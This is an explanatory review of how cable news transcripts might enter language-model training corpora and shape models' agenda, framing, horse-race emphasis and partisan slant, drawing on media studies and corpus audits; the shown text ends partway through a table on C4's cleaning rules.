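# How cable news transcripts in web corpora shape language models' political framing

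## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from very large collections of writing, most of it gathered from the web, and some of that writing was transcribed from television. In the United States, the cable news channels CNN, Fox News and MSNBC (renamed MS NOW in November 2025) broadcast political talk for much of the day, and transcripts of it end up on web pages. The term "cable news" excludes the older broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC, which also carry news.

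Cable news programmes return to some topics and neglect others, treat politics as a contest, and favour different parties depending on the channel. The claim is that language models learn these patterns from the transcripts. This sounds plausible because training rewards models for imitating text, but transcripts can only be a small part of that text, and several later steps could remove or mask their influence.

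### How a language model learns from web text

A model handles text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole corpus, the software is lowering the sum −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it), in which every token contributes one term. A sentence that appears on ten pages therefore counts ten times, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence is fair or slanted.

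Most of a language model's training text comes from a web corpus, a large body of writing that developers collect from web pages and clean. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, names Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of pages, as a main source. Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's staff for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* and warns against calling the archive a copy of the internet. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes, but it is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it.

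Before training, developers filter the raw archive by language, keyword and simple layout rules. Many also use a quality filter, a classifier that scores pages and keeps the best, and most remove duplicate text. Web text still makes up most of the final training mix. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that in Dolma 3 Mix, an open corpus, Common Crawl text has a weight of 76% and English Wikipedia 0.04%. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit, puts the web's share of its own mix at roughly 80%.

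*OPEN-1B* joins documents end to end, with a separator between them, and splits the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. A transcript of an hour of unbroken talk at 150 words a minute is about 12,000 tokens long, so a model would receive it in three or four windows. A heading with the channel's name and the date would normally appear in only one of them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Some developers finish the base model with a shorter stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens, 22.5% of them from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and preferences between answers. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimates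 that two of them contain 0.65 and 0.53 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 trillion in Dolma 1.7, an earlier open corpus. The size of post-training datasets is a poor guide to their influence, because they are used last and bear directly on how the assistant answers.

### Captions and transcripts

Closed captions are the text that a station sends out with its picture so that viewers can read what people are saying. A transcript is any written record of a programme's speech, whether someone made it from the captions, typed it from the recording or ran the sound through speech recognition. Raw captions of live television look little like other prose. This invented passage follows an imaginary vote in the House of Representatives on abolishing the federal tax on inheritances:

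> THE VOTE WAS 214 TO 216 SO THE ESTATE TAX STAYS >> CAN I JUST SAY THE DEATH TAX >> WE'LL GET TO THAT BUT WHO WINS TONIGHT >> WELL THE SPEAKER LOST FOUR OF HIS OWN MEMBERS AND IF YOU LOOK AT THE POLLING IN THOSE DIS >> THEY'RE FARMERS DANA THEY HAVE TO SELL THE [ CROSSTALK ] >> HOLD ON HOLD ON >>> COMING UP THE STORM THAT HAS THE GULF COST ON ALERT

Two arrowheads mark a change of speaker and three mark a new story. "DIS" is the start of "districts", cut short when one guest interrupted another, and "COST" is a captioner's error for "coast". The captions do not name the speakers, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a presenter, a reporter or a party's paid strategist said "death tax".

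A transcript's format affects whether it reaches a model. Baack describes a cleaning rule that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark. The rule would delete the whole passage above but keep most of a typed transcript of the same minute that included names and full stops.

### Agenda setting, framing, horse race and slant

Agenda setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, through how much coverage each issue gets. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) first tested the idea empirically in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, network television news and news magazines that reached the town. They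 found a correlation of +.967 between the emphasis on the main issues in that coverage and the voters' judgements of those issues' importance, where +1 would be a perfect match.

That figure pools all the voters and covers only a handful of issues in one place at one moment, so it cannot show whether voters followed editors or the reverse. Later researchers used panels, time series and laboratory experiments. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 studies and reports that the vast majority of the correlations are +.50 or higher. The effect also depends on the audience. The correlation with television's agenda was +.05 among people with little need for guidance on an election and +.55 among those with a high need. Despite heavy coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, the American public did not judge the president's performance by it. People can disregard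 a story they consider irrelevant, but the pretraining sum has no term for relevance.

Framing is how a text presents the issues it covers. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the judgement and US support for the other side the remedy. A frame can change opinion without changing the facts. Entman describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which 72% of subjects chose a disease programme that would save 200 people out of 600, but only 22% chose it when the text said that 400 would die.

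The distinction between agenda setting and framing has since blurred. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of an issue's attributes, which brings it closer to framing. It is clearer to use "agenda setting" for which issues get attention and "framing" for which aspects of an issue do.

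Horse-race framing presents politics as a contest, stressing polls, tactics and who is winning instead of policy. It is a special case because it fits any issue. *The framing of politics as strategy and game* (Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese, 2012) divides such coverage into a game frame (winners and losers, polls, likely outcomes) and a strategy frame (motives, tactics, campaign style, the role of the press).

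Thomas Patterson measured the pattern in the 1976 presidential election, before any cable news channel existed. The Social Science Research Council's *The Role of the Mass Media in Presidential Campaigns* reports that half or more of every outlet's election coverage dealt with the competition between the candidates, and about 30% with substance. The focus on competition was strongest on television. Patterson's interviewers also questioned a panel of 1,200 voters up to seven times. The voters ranked policy and leadership highest before the campaign, but during it they named the race itself as the election's most important aspect. The claim supposes that coverage affects models in a similar way.

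Figures for horse-race coverage depend heavily on how stories are coded. Aalberg and colleagues report two counts from the *New York Times*. Patterson coded each front-page election story by its dominant frame and found that the game frame's share rose from under 50% in 1960 to over 80% in 1992. Benoit and colleagues coded election coverage by topic and found that the horse race averaged 40% between 1952 and 2000, with no steady rise. Anyone who codes a model's answers also has to choose between coding by dominant frame and coding by topic.

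Partisan slant is a text's tendency to favour one party or side. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured it by identifying phrases that one party in Congress used far more than the other in 2005, then scoring 433 newspapers by which party's phrases their news pages resembled. For example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The index compares newspapers with one another, and no score marks unbiased reporting. A newspaper's score can also reflect the subjects it covers rather than its slant. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it printed "African American" so often, and Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded it. Researchers now study partisanship in television speech too, as in *Asymmetric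 rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026).

The imaginary House vote shows how the four come apart, in coverage and in what a model might write.

| Term | In coverage of the vote | In a model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | The vote gets forty minutes and a hospital strike gets two | Asked for the country's main problems, the model lists taxes and omits hospitals |
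| Framing | The tax forces families to sell farms, so Congress should abolish it | Asked what the tax does, the model explains it through farms and leaves out large fortunes |
| Horse-race framing | The Speaker lost four members and looks weak before the midterms | Asked what the bill would have done, the model describes who gained from its defeat |
| Partisan slant | Presenters say "death tax" throughout | The model adopts one party's name for the tax without being prompted |

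A segment can score high on one row and zero on another. For example, a segment in which two strategists from opposite parties spend ten minutes discussing the Speaker's prospects is pure horse-race coverage with no slant. A test showing that a model is politically balanced therefore doesn't show whether it describes politics as a game.

### Four links that must all hold

The claim depends on four conditions. The corpus must contain cable news transcripts. Enough of them must remain after cleaning, or they must recur often enough, to matter. Training on them must change how a model treats politics. That change must persist through post-training and appear in the model's answers. No published study tests all four conditions for cable news. The closest, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), examines political text in both kinds of data but does not analyze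 cable news separately.

Corpus audits can determine whether a corpus contains cable news transcripts. Researchers search an open corpus for web addresses or for wording that only a transcript would contain. *Who Put the I in AI?* applies this method to another question, searching for exact phrases in Dolma 1.7 and an older corpus, the Pile. Its search is case-sensitive and covers each phrase in lower case and as the start of a sentence, so a similar search for cable text would miss captions in capitals. Researchers can also audit only published data. *From Tokens To Agents* distinguishes proprietary models, open-weight models, which anyone can run but whose data may stay private, and the few models whose developers also release the data. Even for those few, the corpus searched may not exactly match the training data. Dolma 1.7 is only a stand-in for the training mixture of OLMo 2, the model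 in the phrase study.

Three channels talking around the clock at 150 words a minute would produce about 315 million tokens a year. Twenty years of transcripts, each posted online once, would total 6.3 billion tokens. This rough ceiling is about 0.13% of the Common Crawl text in Dolma 3 Mix, which is very little, but more than twice the Wikipedia text in the same corpus. The real amount depends on filtering and on how many copies exist, so the relevant evidence is counts of text before and after cleaning, together with studies of how repetition affects a model. *OPEN-1B* states that its model sees no document twice, but two sites that post the same transcript supply two documents unless deduplication, which filters out identical or nearly identical texts, removes one of them.

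Whether the transcripts change the model is a causal question, and only experiments answer it well. The cleanest experiment would train two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include the transcripts. Continued pretraining, in which researchers give an existing model further next-token training on a chosen set of texts, takes less compute. A resemblance between cable's language and a model's is much weaker evidence, because a model that writes "death tax" could have learned it from congressional speeches or newspapers. Entman cautions that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee its influence on the audience, and something similar may hold for models. A model can learn the language of cable news but produce it only when a prompt resembles cable news.

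The natural way to test the last link is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it on the same political questions, measuring each row of the table separately. Inspecting the post-training data is a weaker substitute. *Who Put the I in AI?* counts phrases in a preference dataset, but its totals include rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so a phrase could be common because the training steers the model away from it.

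## Content analyses: what cable news says and how it says it

Researchers have measured political speech on Fox News, MSNBC and CNN over more than a decade and found that the three channels differ clearly from the broadcast networks in slant, tone and choice of topic. The exception is horse-race coverage, which is also common in newspapers and on the broadcast networks.

### Twelve years of captions on one scale

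In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Upasana Dutta and colleagues analyzed 408,464 news episodes that six stations aired between January 2013 and March 2025. A monitoring company had extracted the text from the stations' closed captions. The researchers removed the advertisements and split the rest into 3.5 million segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of talk. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored segments from 10,000 episodes on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Using it on the whole archive would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small neural network on half of these episodes to predict GPT-4o's scores. The network's predictions correlated with GPT-4o's scores at 0.90 on the other half, and the researchers used it to score the rest of the archive.

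The median score on ABC, CBS and NBC stayed between 49.5 and 50.0 for the whole period. The cable channels' scores were further from the middle and changed during that time.

| | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the median score, 2013–2025 | 68.4 to 81.2 | 26.7 to 50.0 | 31.1 to 51.0 |
| Average, 2013–2016 | 68.6 | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| Average, 2017–2020 | 74.9 | 34.3 | 42.0 |
| Episodes scoring below 40 or above 60 | over 90% | about 55% | 30% |
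| Segments supporting the channel's own side | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Segments criticizing the other side | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Segments with inflammatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Segments focused on facts | 16.6% | 32.9% | 49.4% |

Fox News moved right after every election, whichever party won. MSNBC and CNN moved left while Donald Trump was president and became more moderate after Joe Biden's election. Both moved left again in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended federal protection of abortion rights, and MSNBC stayed there.

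Programmes on the same channel also differ. On Fox, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and *Special Report*, the channel's main newscast, averaged 68.1. On MSNBC, *The Rachel Maddow Show* averaged 30.5 and *Morning Joe* averaged 40.0. A corpus with many transcripts of one programme would therefore represent its channel poorly.

### Praise and attack

GPT-4o had to explain each score in fewer than 30 words. The researchers identified eight recurring features in these explanations. Six concern the parties: criticism of Democratic or Republican views, support for either, and blame for either. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on facts. A formula that adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each feature explains 73% of the variance in the scores of new segments, compared with 80% for the neural network, which uses the full text.

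The formula starts at 50.4. Support for Republican views adds 17.1 points and criticism of Democratic views adds 8.6, so a segment with both would score about 76. A segment that supports Democratic views and criticizes Republican ones would score about 32. Inflammatory language adds only 1.2 points, so it is a poor guide to which side a segment takes. A focus on facts makes no difference to the score.

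Fox's segments supported Republican views more often than they criticized Democratic ones, while MSNBC's and CNN's criticized Republican views more often than they supported Democratic ones. Fox also tended to do both in the same segment. The odds that a Fox segment supported Republican views were 12.6 times higher if it also criticized Democratic ones; the corresponding figure for MSNBC was 4.2. How much MSNBC and CNN favored criticism over support depended heavily on who was in power. In segments about the presidential administration during Trump's first term, the share that criticized Republicans exceeded the share that supported Democrats by about 50 percentage points on both channels.

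A model that had absorbed MSNBC's transcripts from those years might be hostile to Republican politicians without holding many Democratic policy positions, and a questionnaire about policy would miss that influence. Attack is also common in online news, though. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 140,000 online articles that ten publishers ran in 2024 and found that outlets covering politics focused more on criticizing their opponents than on supporting their own side.

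### Which topics, and in what words

A slant score mixes two things that could affect a model separately: what a channel covers and how it talks about it. Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, in *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news*, separated them, using transcripts from the same six stations between December 2012 and October 2022. (Two of the researchers, Homa Hosseinmardi and Duncan Watts, also worked on the study of rhetorical strategies.) They sorted 13.4 million short segments into 24 political and social topics and calculated each topic's share of each station's words. The distance between two stations is the average gap across the topics:

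distance = Σ |share on station A − share on station B| / 24

ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close together for the whole decade, while all three cable channels moved away from them. CNN and MSNBC grew more alike, and Fox moved away from both. Compared with the broadcast networks, Fox gave more time to the economy, taxes, immigration and terrorism, and MSNBC gave more to abortion and ethnicity. The broadcast networks tended to give the most time to education, technology and drugs. The 24 topics together covered 55% of cable segments but only 28% of broadcast ones. Dutta and colleagues similarly found that about three quarters of broadcast news time went to crime and to miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport.

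Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured treatment by how well a listener could guess which of two stations a single word or two-word phrase came from when both were discussing the same topic. A score of 0.50 means the listener is only guessing. The score for cable against broadcast began at about 0.54 and rose by 0.016, while the score for Fox rose by 0.025. These small numbers are for one phrase, and a listener who hears more can guess better. When economists applied the measure to speeches in Congress, a score of 0.54 meant that a listener could name the speaker's party with 73% confidence after a minute.

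After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, for example, a speaker on CNN connected the death to the treatment of Black Americans under segregation, while a speaker on Fox listed the local officials who were Democrats. The measure can't show whether such a difference comes from choosing another aspect of the story or from describing the same aspect in other words, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues don't try to separate the two.

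The guessing game resembles pretraining. A model predicts the next word more accurately if the preceding words identify the channel, so training should push it to keep the channels' styles separate. Leaving out the opinion shows would not solve the problem, because cable's hard news contributed more than its talk shows to the growing gap between cable and broadcast, even though the talk shows had the most distinctive language.

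Benson and Cruickshank (2023), in *Developing a Natural Language Understanding Model to Characterize Cable News Bias*, found a similar pattern without using a left–right scale. They extracted the most common names from 14,000 cable transcripts from 2020 and had GPT-4 label each sentence about a name as positive, neutral or negative toward it. An algorithm then grouped programmes that discussed the same names with similar attitudes. The groups mostly matched the channels. On an index where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one, the monthly scores ranged from 0.06 in January to 0.71 in October.

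A simpler tool that rates whether a sentence sounds positive or negative overall barely separated the programmes. Calling an investigation of Trump a fraud and saying that it exposed his failures are both negative, but they take opposite sides. Benson and Cruickshank had no human labels to check the GPT-4 labels against, and the groupings are more trustworthy than any single score. In April 2020, for example, Fox's *The Five* scored as slightly more negative about Trump than *CNN Newsroom*, which is hard to believe as a measure of attitude.

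### Fewer arguments on air

Zaman and Garimella (2025), in *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows*, tested whether debate shows present both sides of a question, using more than 21,000 episodes of 24 programmes broadcast between 2010 and 2024. They paired hosts' statements with guests' replies and trained a language model to label each of the 2.13 million pairs. The model was right 89% of the time on a hand-checked validation set. It labelled 54% of the replies neutral, 30% agreement and 16% disagreement.

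Disagreement also fell between 2017 and 2024, by roughly a third on Fox and a quarter on CNN. By 2024, guests on Fox agreed with the host in about 55% of exchanges and disagreed in just over 10%. On *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, disagreement fell from about a third of exchanges in 2017 to 15% when the show ended in 2023. But it stayed near 8% on *Special Report*, and on *Gutfeld!* it rose from 3% to 12% around the time the show moved to a late-night slot.

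On all three channels, abortion and immigration were among the five topics with the least disagreement, while the economy, elections and COVID-19 were among the five with the most. Choice of guests explains much of this. Fox invited mostly Republicans and MSNBC mostly Democrats. Fox's hosts and guests disagreed equally often whether the guest was a Republican or a Democrat.

The results for Fox are the most reliable because it has the longest series. The MSNBC results are doubtful because 648 of the 1,828 episodes that Zaman and Garimella count as MSNBC's are from *The Savage Nation*, the title of a talk show by the conservative radio host Michael Savage. Until February 2021 it is the only "MSNBC" programme in the sample, so the reported decline on that channel means little. The early figure for *Hannity* is also uncertain because the paper gives disagreement in the early 2010s as 11.5% in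 one place and near 25% in another.

Proximity in the text matters for a language model because training windows hold only a few thousand tokens. On these shows, speakers will usually follow a claim about abortion with agreement or a change of subject, so a corpus can contain both sides of the debate and still rarely show one answering the other.

### The horse race is not cable's own

At Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Thomas Patterson has continued the work of the 1976 study. His *News Coverage of the 2016 General Election* averages coverage across five newspapers and the main newscasts of five television networks, including CNN and Fox. Policy issues received 10% of the coverage, and the horse race received more than four times as much. Controversies such as Hillary Clinton's emails and Donald Trump's tax returns received another 17%.

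*A Tale of Two Elections* (Patterson, 2020) compared coverage of the 2020 presidential campaign on *CBS Evening News* and Fox's *Special Report*. Horse-race stories made up three quarters of CBS's reports on Biden and slightly more than a third of its reports on Trump. On Fox, they made up half of the reports on Biden and just over a quarter of those on Trump. Trump received about twice as much coverage as Biden on CBS and one and a half times as much on Fox. Weighted by each candidate's amount of coverage, these shares imply that the horse race made up nearly half of CBS's candidate coverage and a little over a third of Fox's.

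Patterson suggests several possible reasons why the broadcast network covered the race more than the cable channel did. Fox's newscast is twice as long, which leaves room for other stories. A partisan outlet may also care more about policy and leadership, where the parties differ, and Fox may not have wanted to dwell on a race that its preferred candidate was losing.

These studies leave out talk shows, which fill much of cable's schedule and may well have a higher rate of horse-race coverage. Even so, they seriously weaken one part of the claim, because counts from the *New York Times* show that newspapers covered politics this way before cable news existed. A model that describes every bill in terms of who gained from it could have learned this from almost any American political reporting. Cable transcripts might add to the habit, but finding it in a model's answers would not be evidence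 that it came from cable. If *Special Report* were typical of Fox, adding Fox transcripts to a corpus of mainstream election news could even reduce the share of horse-race text.

Horse-race coverage also makes slant harder to measure, because the candidate who leads in the polls gets favourable stories. Even on Fox, positive horse-race reports about Biden outnumbered negative ones by four to one, while 94% of the reports on his policies that had a clear tone were negative. If a model were trained on that newscast, most of the favourable text about Biden in its training data would come from stories about polls.

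### Judging slant with a language model

GPT-4o may be a biased measure of slant, since it was trained on web text and several studies have found that it leans left on some tasks. This problem is worse when studying whether cable transcripts shape language models. If training had led GPT-4o to treat one channel's way of talking as normal, it might score that channel too close to 50.

Dutta and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings in several ways. Three trained research assistants rated 250 segments, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92. The model agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement was just as good on segments that aired after GPT-4o's training data ended, so it did not simply come from training data about those broadcasts. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 10,000 episodes with four other models, including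 xAI's Grok, which others have described as leaning conservative. Some gave more extreme scores and others more moderate ones, but the main findings held with all four.

GPT-4o supplied both the eight features and the scores they explain, which creates a second circularity. When the researchers re-estimated the formula with the human ratings, all six party features kept their direction and remained statistically significant.

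The checks strongly support the order of the channels and their movement over time, but are less convincing about where neutral lies. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants might share GPT-4o's liberal bias, and Haider and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility for their human raters. A small error in the neutral point would change some conclusions. Fox averaged 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3 in 2017–2020, so if the true neutral point were 54.6 instead of 50, the two would have been equally partisan.

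Methods that don't ask a language model for a verdict partly avoid this problem. The phrase-guessing measure, which only counts words, correlated with the human ratings at 0.82 on the cable segments in the sample. The older approach of looking for phrases typical of each party in Congress correlated at only 0.23 on television. Most of cable's slant may lie in words other than party phrases like "death tax", so searching a model's answers for those phrases could miss it.

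A neutral score can also hide one-sided coverage. CBS scores about 50 on GPT-4o's scale, yet Patterson found that 95% of its 2020 campaign reports on Trump with a clear tone were negative and 89% of those on Biden were positive. These results are compatible because the scale covers every kind of news, including crime and weather, while Patterson counted only reports on the candidates and treated bad news as negative even when it was true. But a model answering a question about Trump will draw on the coverage of Trump in its training data, and neutral reports on other subjects won't offset that coverage.

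### What a model would absorb

Suppose that a model did learn from a large body of cable transcripts. These studies suggest what to look for.

A model trained on these transcripts would probably give more weight to presidents, elections, immigration and abortion, and less to education, technology and drugs. Some of these priorities would be out of date, because coverage of abortion jumped in 2022 and coverage of health care peaked in 2020, and a corpus that pools a decade of transcripts would not necessarily give more weight to the latest year.

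A model trained on cable news transcripts should sound more combative than broadcast news. About 21% of segments on the three cable channels contain inflammatory language and about 32% focus on facts, with each channel weighted by its number of segments. The model should also predict agreement more often than disagreement after a host gives an opinion, because the next speaker is about twice as likely to agree as to disagree.

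The direction of the slant depends on which channels' transcripts the corpus contains. The table below combines the channels' average scores, again weighted by their number of segments. It is a rough guide because the weights cover the whole period from 2013 to 2025.

| Transcripts in the corpus | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News only | 68.6 | 74.9 |
| CNN only | 50.2 | 42.0 |
| CNN and MSNBC | 48.0 | 37.9 |
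| Fox News and CNN | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| All three | 54.9 | 50.3 |

Cable news therefore has no single slant that a model could learn. A corpus with only CNN's transcripts from Trump's first term would lean left, and adding Fox's would make it lean right. With all three channels, the average for those years is almost exactly neutral.

That average would not make the model neutral. Over the whole period, roughly six in ten cable episodes fall outside the band from 40 to 60, and a model learns to continue the text it is given rather than to match the average of its training data. Given an opening in the style of *Hannity* or *The Rachel Maddow Show*, it could continue in the same style. A test that averaged its answers to both might find no political leaning.

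## Corpus audits: how transcripts reach training data and how much survives

Which way cable transcripts would push a model depends on which ones are in its corpus, and the collections that television researchers use don't show that. The monitoring company that supplied the captions for *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* captured them from broadcasts with its own receivers. Other researchers take typed transcripts from LexisNexis, a subscription database. The crawlers that fetch pages for archives such as Common Crawl reach neither source, and they find a broadcast's words only where someone has put them on an open web page.

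### From the studio to a web page

The channels' own websites are the most direct source. CNN has posted transcripts of its programmes for many years, and Fox News and MSNBC have posted them for some of their shows. Researchers copied CNN's interview transcripts into MediaSum, a downloadable dataset of several hundred thousand interviews from CNN and the public radio network NPR.

Anyone can partly check how many of these pages ended up in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a training corpus built from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a searchable copy online and, in *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus*, list newspapers such as the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Guardian* among the 25 websites that supply the most text. Willison (2023), in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots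 sound smart*, describes a *Washington Post* tool that looks up any site's rank and number of tokens. Willison's own blog ranks 106,649th and supplies 189,767 tokens, about as much text as sixteen hours of cable talk. The token count for a cable channel's site is only an upper limit on its transcripts, because the site also carries ordinary articles.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, also records television news and puts the captions online in its TV News Archive. notnews' *archive_news_cc*, a set of scripts and data by Suriyan Laohaprapanon and Gaurav Sood, shows how accessible those captions were. One script searches the collection for each programme's identifier, which combines the channel, show, date and time. Another uses the identifier to download an ordinary HTML page of captions, and a third extracts the text. The scripts retrieved captions for nearly 1.3 million news shows.

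If a script could download those pages, a web crawler could too, but that doesn't show that Common Crawl's crawler did. Laohaprapanon and Sood also posted the collected captions as large compressed files on Harvard Dataverse, a research repository. A crawler looking for web pages would probably skip these files, though a developer could download them on purpose.

The archive is uneven across the three channels. Zaman and Garimella, who used it to study debate shows, needed captions that name the host at each change of speaker, and most of Fox's captions did this while most of CNN's and MSNBC's did not. They also found no episodes of *Hannity* or *Special Report* for 2014–2017. To restore some balance, they downloaded show audio from Apple Podcasts and transcribed it with Whisper, a speech recognition model. A developer who did the same on a large scale would have cable transcripts that never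 appeared on a web page, so an audit of Common Crawl would miss them.

### YouTube and film subtitles

Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* traced the videos in YouTube Subtitles, a 2020 dataset that is part of the Pile. The dataset contains 489 million words from 173,536 videos on more than 48,000 channels. Its creator, Sid Black, chose the videos with 495 search terms, including "Ben Shapiro", "infowars", "Uighurs" and "cake recipe". Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Anthropic all used the Pile to train AI models.

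Cable news is hard to find in the published account of that dataset. Proof News names three news organizations, the *Wall Street Journal*, NPR and the BBC. The dataset also includes political talk, including nearly 160 videos from *The David Pakman Show*, a left-leaning YouTube programme. Even if all of its text came from cable, the dataset would equal only about a quarter of what the three channels broadcast between 2013 and early 2025, and some of that text is translated into other languages.

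Later video datasets contain far more cable news. Nieman Lab (2025) searched a database that *The Atlantic* built from more than a dozen sets of training videos, and found over 88,000 videos from Fox News's YouTube channels, including Fox Business. A set by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI contains about 36,000 Fox videos, and one by Microsoft contains over 13,000. If each of the 88,000 videos were a five-minute clip of 800 words, they would total about 70 million words, or 11% of Fox's output since 2013.

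Those numbers are weak evidence of what language models were trained on. Companies have used these sets mainly to develop video generators. *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (beSpacific, 2025) also reproduces a note from *The Atlantic* warning that a company may not have used every video in a set. And YouTube has its own mix of political commentators. Nieman Lab found over 15,000 of Pakman's videos in the database but only 460 from Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator with more than twice as many subscribers.

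The Pile also contains OpenSubtitles, a collection of subtitles from DVDs, home video and streaming services. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) found a dozen CNN Films features in it, along with episodes of CBS's *60 Minutes* and PBS's *Frontline*. These are edited documentaries and reports. Daily cable talk shows such as *Hannity* aren't sold on DVD, so a collection of this kind is unlikely to hold many of their episodes.

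### What blocking a crawler changes

Publishers can close some of these routes. A BBC spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the broadcaster had taken steps to keep OpenAI's and Common Crawl's crawlers off its websites. Such a block stops new collection from one site, but it doesn't affect Common Crawl's earlier snapshots or copies elsewhere, such as captions in the Internet Archive or long quotations on other websites.

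Blocking could also change the balance between channels. If one cable channel blocked crawlers and its rival did not, the rival's transcripts would make up a growing share of the cable text in newer snapshots. Because CNN leaned left in 2017–2020 and Fox leaned right, a decision about copyright could change which way a corpus's cable text leans.

### Slant that arrives through local newspapers

Cable news language can enter a corpus through text other than transcripts. The simplest way is quotation, as when a news article repeats what a guest said on Fox the night before. Less obviously, news outlets may imitate the language used on cable. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Galletta and Ash (2020) tested whether local newspapers adopt the language of the cable channels that people in their area watch. They collected transcripts of about 40,000 prime-time episodes from 2005 to 2008, and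 roughly the first 80 words of each of 16 million articles from 305 newspapers.

They began by training a classifier to tell Fox from CNN and MSNBC. It breaks an 80-word piece of transcript into two-word phrases, counts how often each of 2,000 informative phrases occurs, and multiplies each count by a weight that it has learned for the phrase. It then turns the sum into a probability:

P(Fox) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ weight × count))

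Phrases about American troops, the border and support for guns raise the probability that a transcript came from Fox, while phrases about the gay community and alleged crimes lower it. The classifier was right 73% of the time on transcripts left out of its training, compared with 50% for guessing. The same formula measures how closely the opening of a newspaper article resembles Fox's language as opposed to that of its rivals.

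A conservative area may have both more Fox viewers and a more conservative newspaper, so comparing newspapers with local viewing figures would prove little. Widmer and colleagues instead used channels' positions in the local cable line-up, which vary from place to place and affect how many people watch each channel. They found no correlation between these positions and the local characteristics that predict viewing or newspaper content, so the differences in viewing caused by position work much like an experiment. When a channel's position raised its viewership by one standard deviation, the language of local newspapers moved towards that channel by about a third of a standard deviation.

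More exposure to Fox relative to its rivals made newspapers with a history of endorsing Republicans sound more like Fox, but it made those that had endorsed Democrats sound more like CNN and MSNBC. A corpus with both kinds of newspaper could therefore become more divided without its average slant changing much.

This is the best causal evidence in this section, but it is old and preliminary. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of C4's documents date from 2011–2019, after the period Widmer and colleagues studied, and local papers may have responded differently since. Like other measures of slant, the classifier's score also reflects which subjects a paper covers.

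If the effect persists, a count of transcripts understates cable's reach. Even the best-controlled training experiment would measure only the transcripts' direct effect, because two corpora that differ only in whether they include cable transcripts would still share the newspapers that cable had influenced.

### What C4's cleaning rules do to a transcript

Crawled pages must still pass through cleaning. The April 2019 snapshot contained 1.4 trillion tokens that a language detector identified as English. After the rest of the cleaning, 156 billion remained, or about 11%. Dodge and colleagues describe the main rules. The software deletes every line that does not end in a closing punctuation mark or that has fewer than three words. It discards any document that has fewer than five sentences, contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or includes any word from a list of obscene and otherwise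 "bad" words.

Captions fare badly under the first rule, as the shouted passage about the estate tax showed. Adding punctuation may not help much, because captions appear on screen in short lines. If a web page keeps those line breaks, only lines that finish a sentence will survive, so a fifteen-word sentence spread evenly over three lines would lose its first ten words. If the page runs an hour of captions into one paragraph, the software treats it as a single line and checks only how it ends, so a missing full stop at the end could delete the whole hour.

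Typed transcripts survive the rules much better because each speaker's turn usually forms its own paragraph and ends like a normal sentence, but they still lose some text.

| Part of a typed transcript | What C4's rules do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's name and air date | Delete it | No closing punctuation |
| A host's full question, with the host's name in front | Keep it | Long enough, ends in a question mark |
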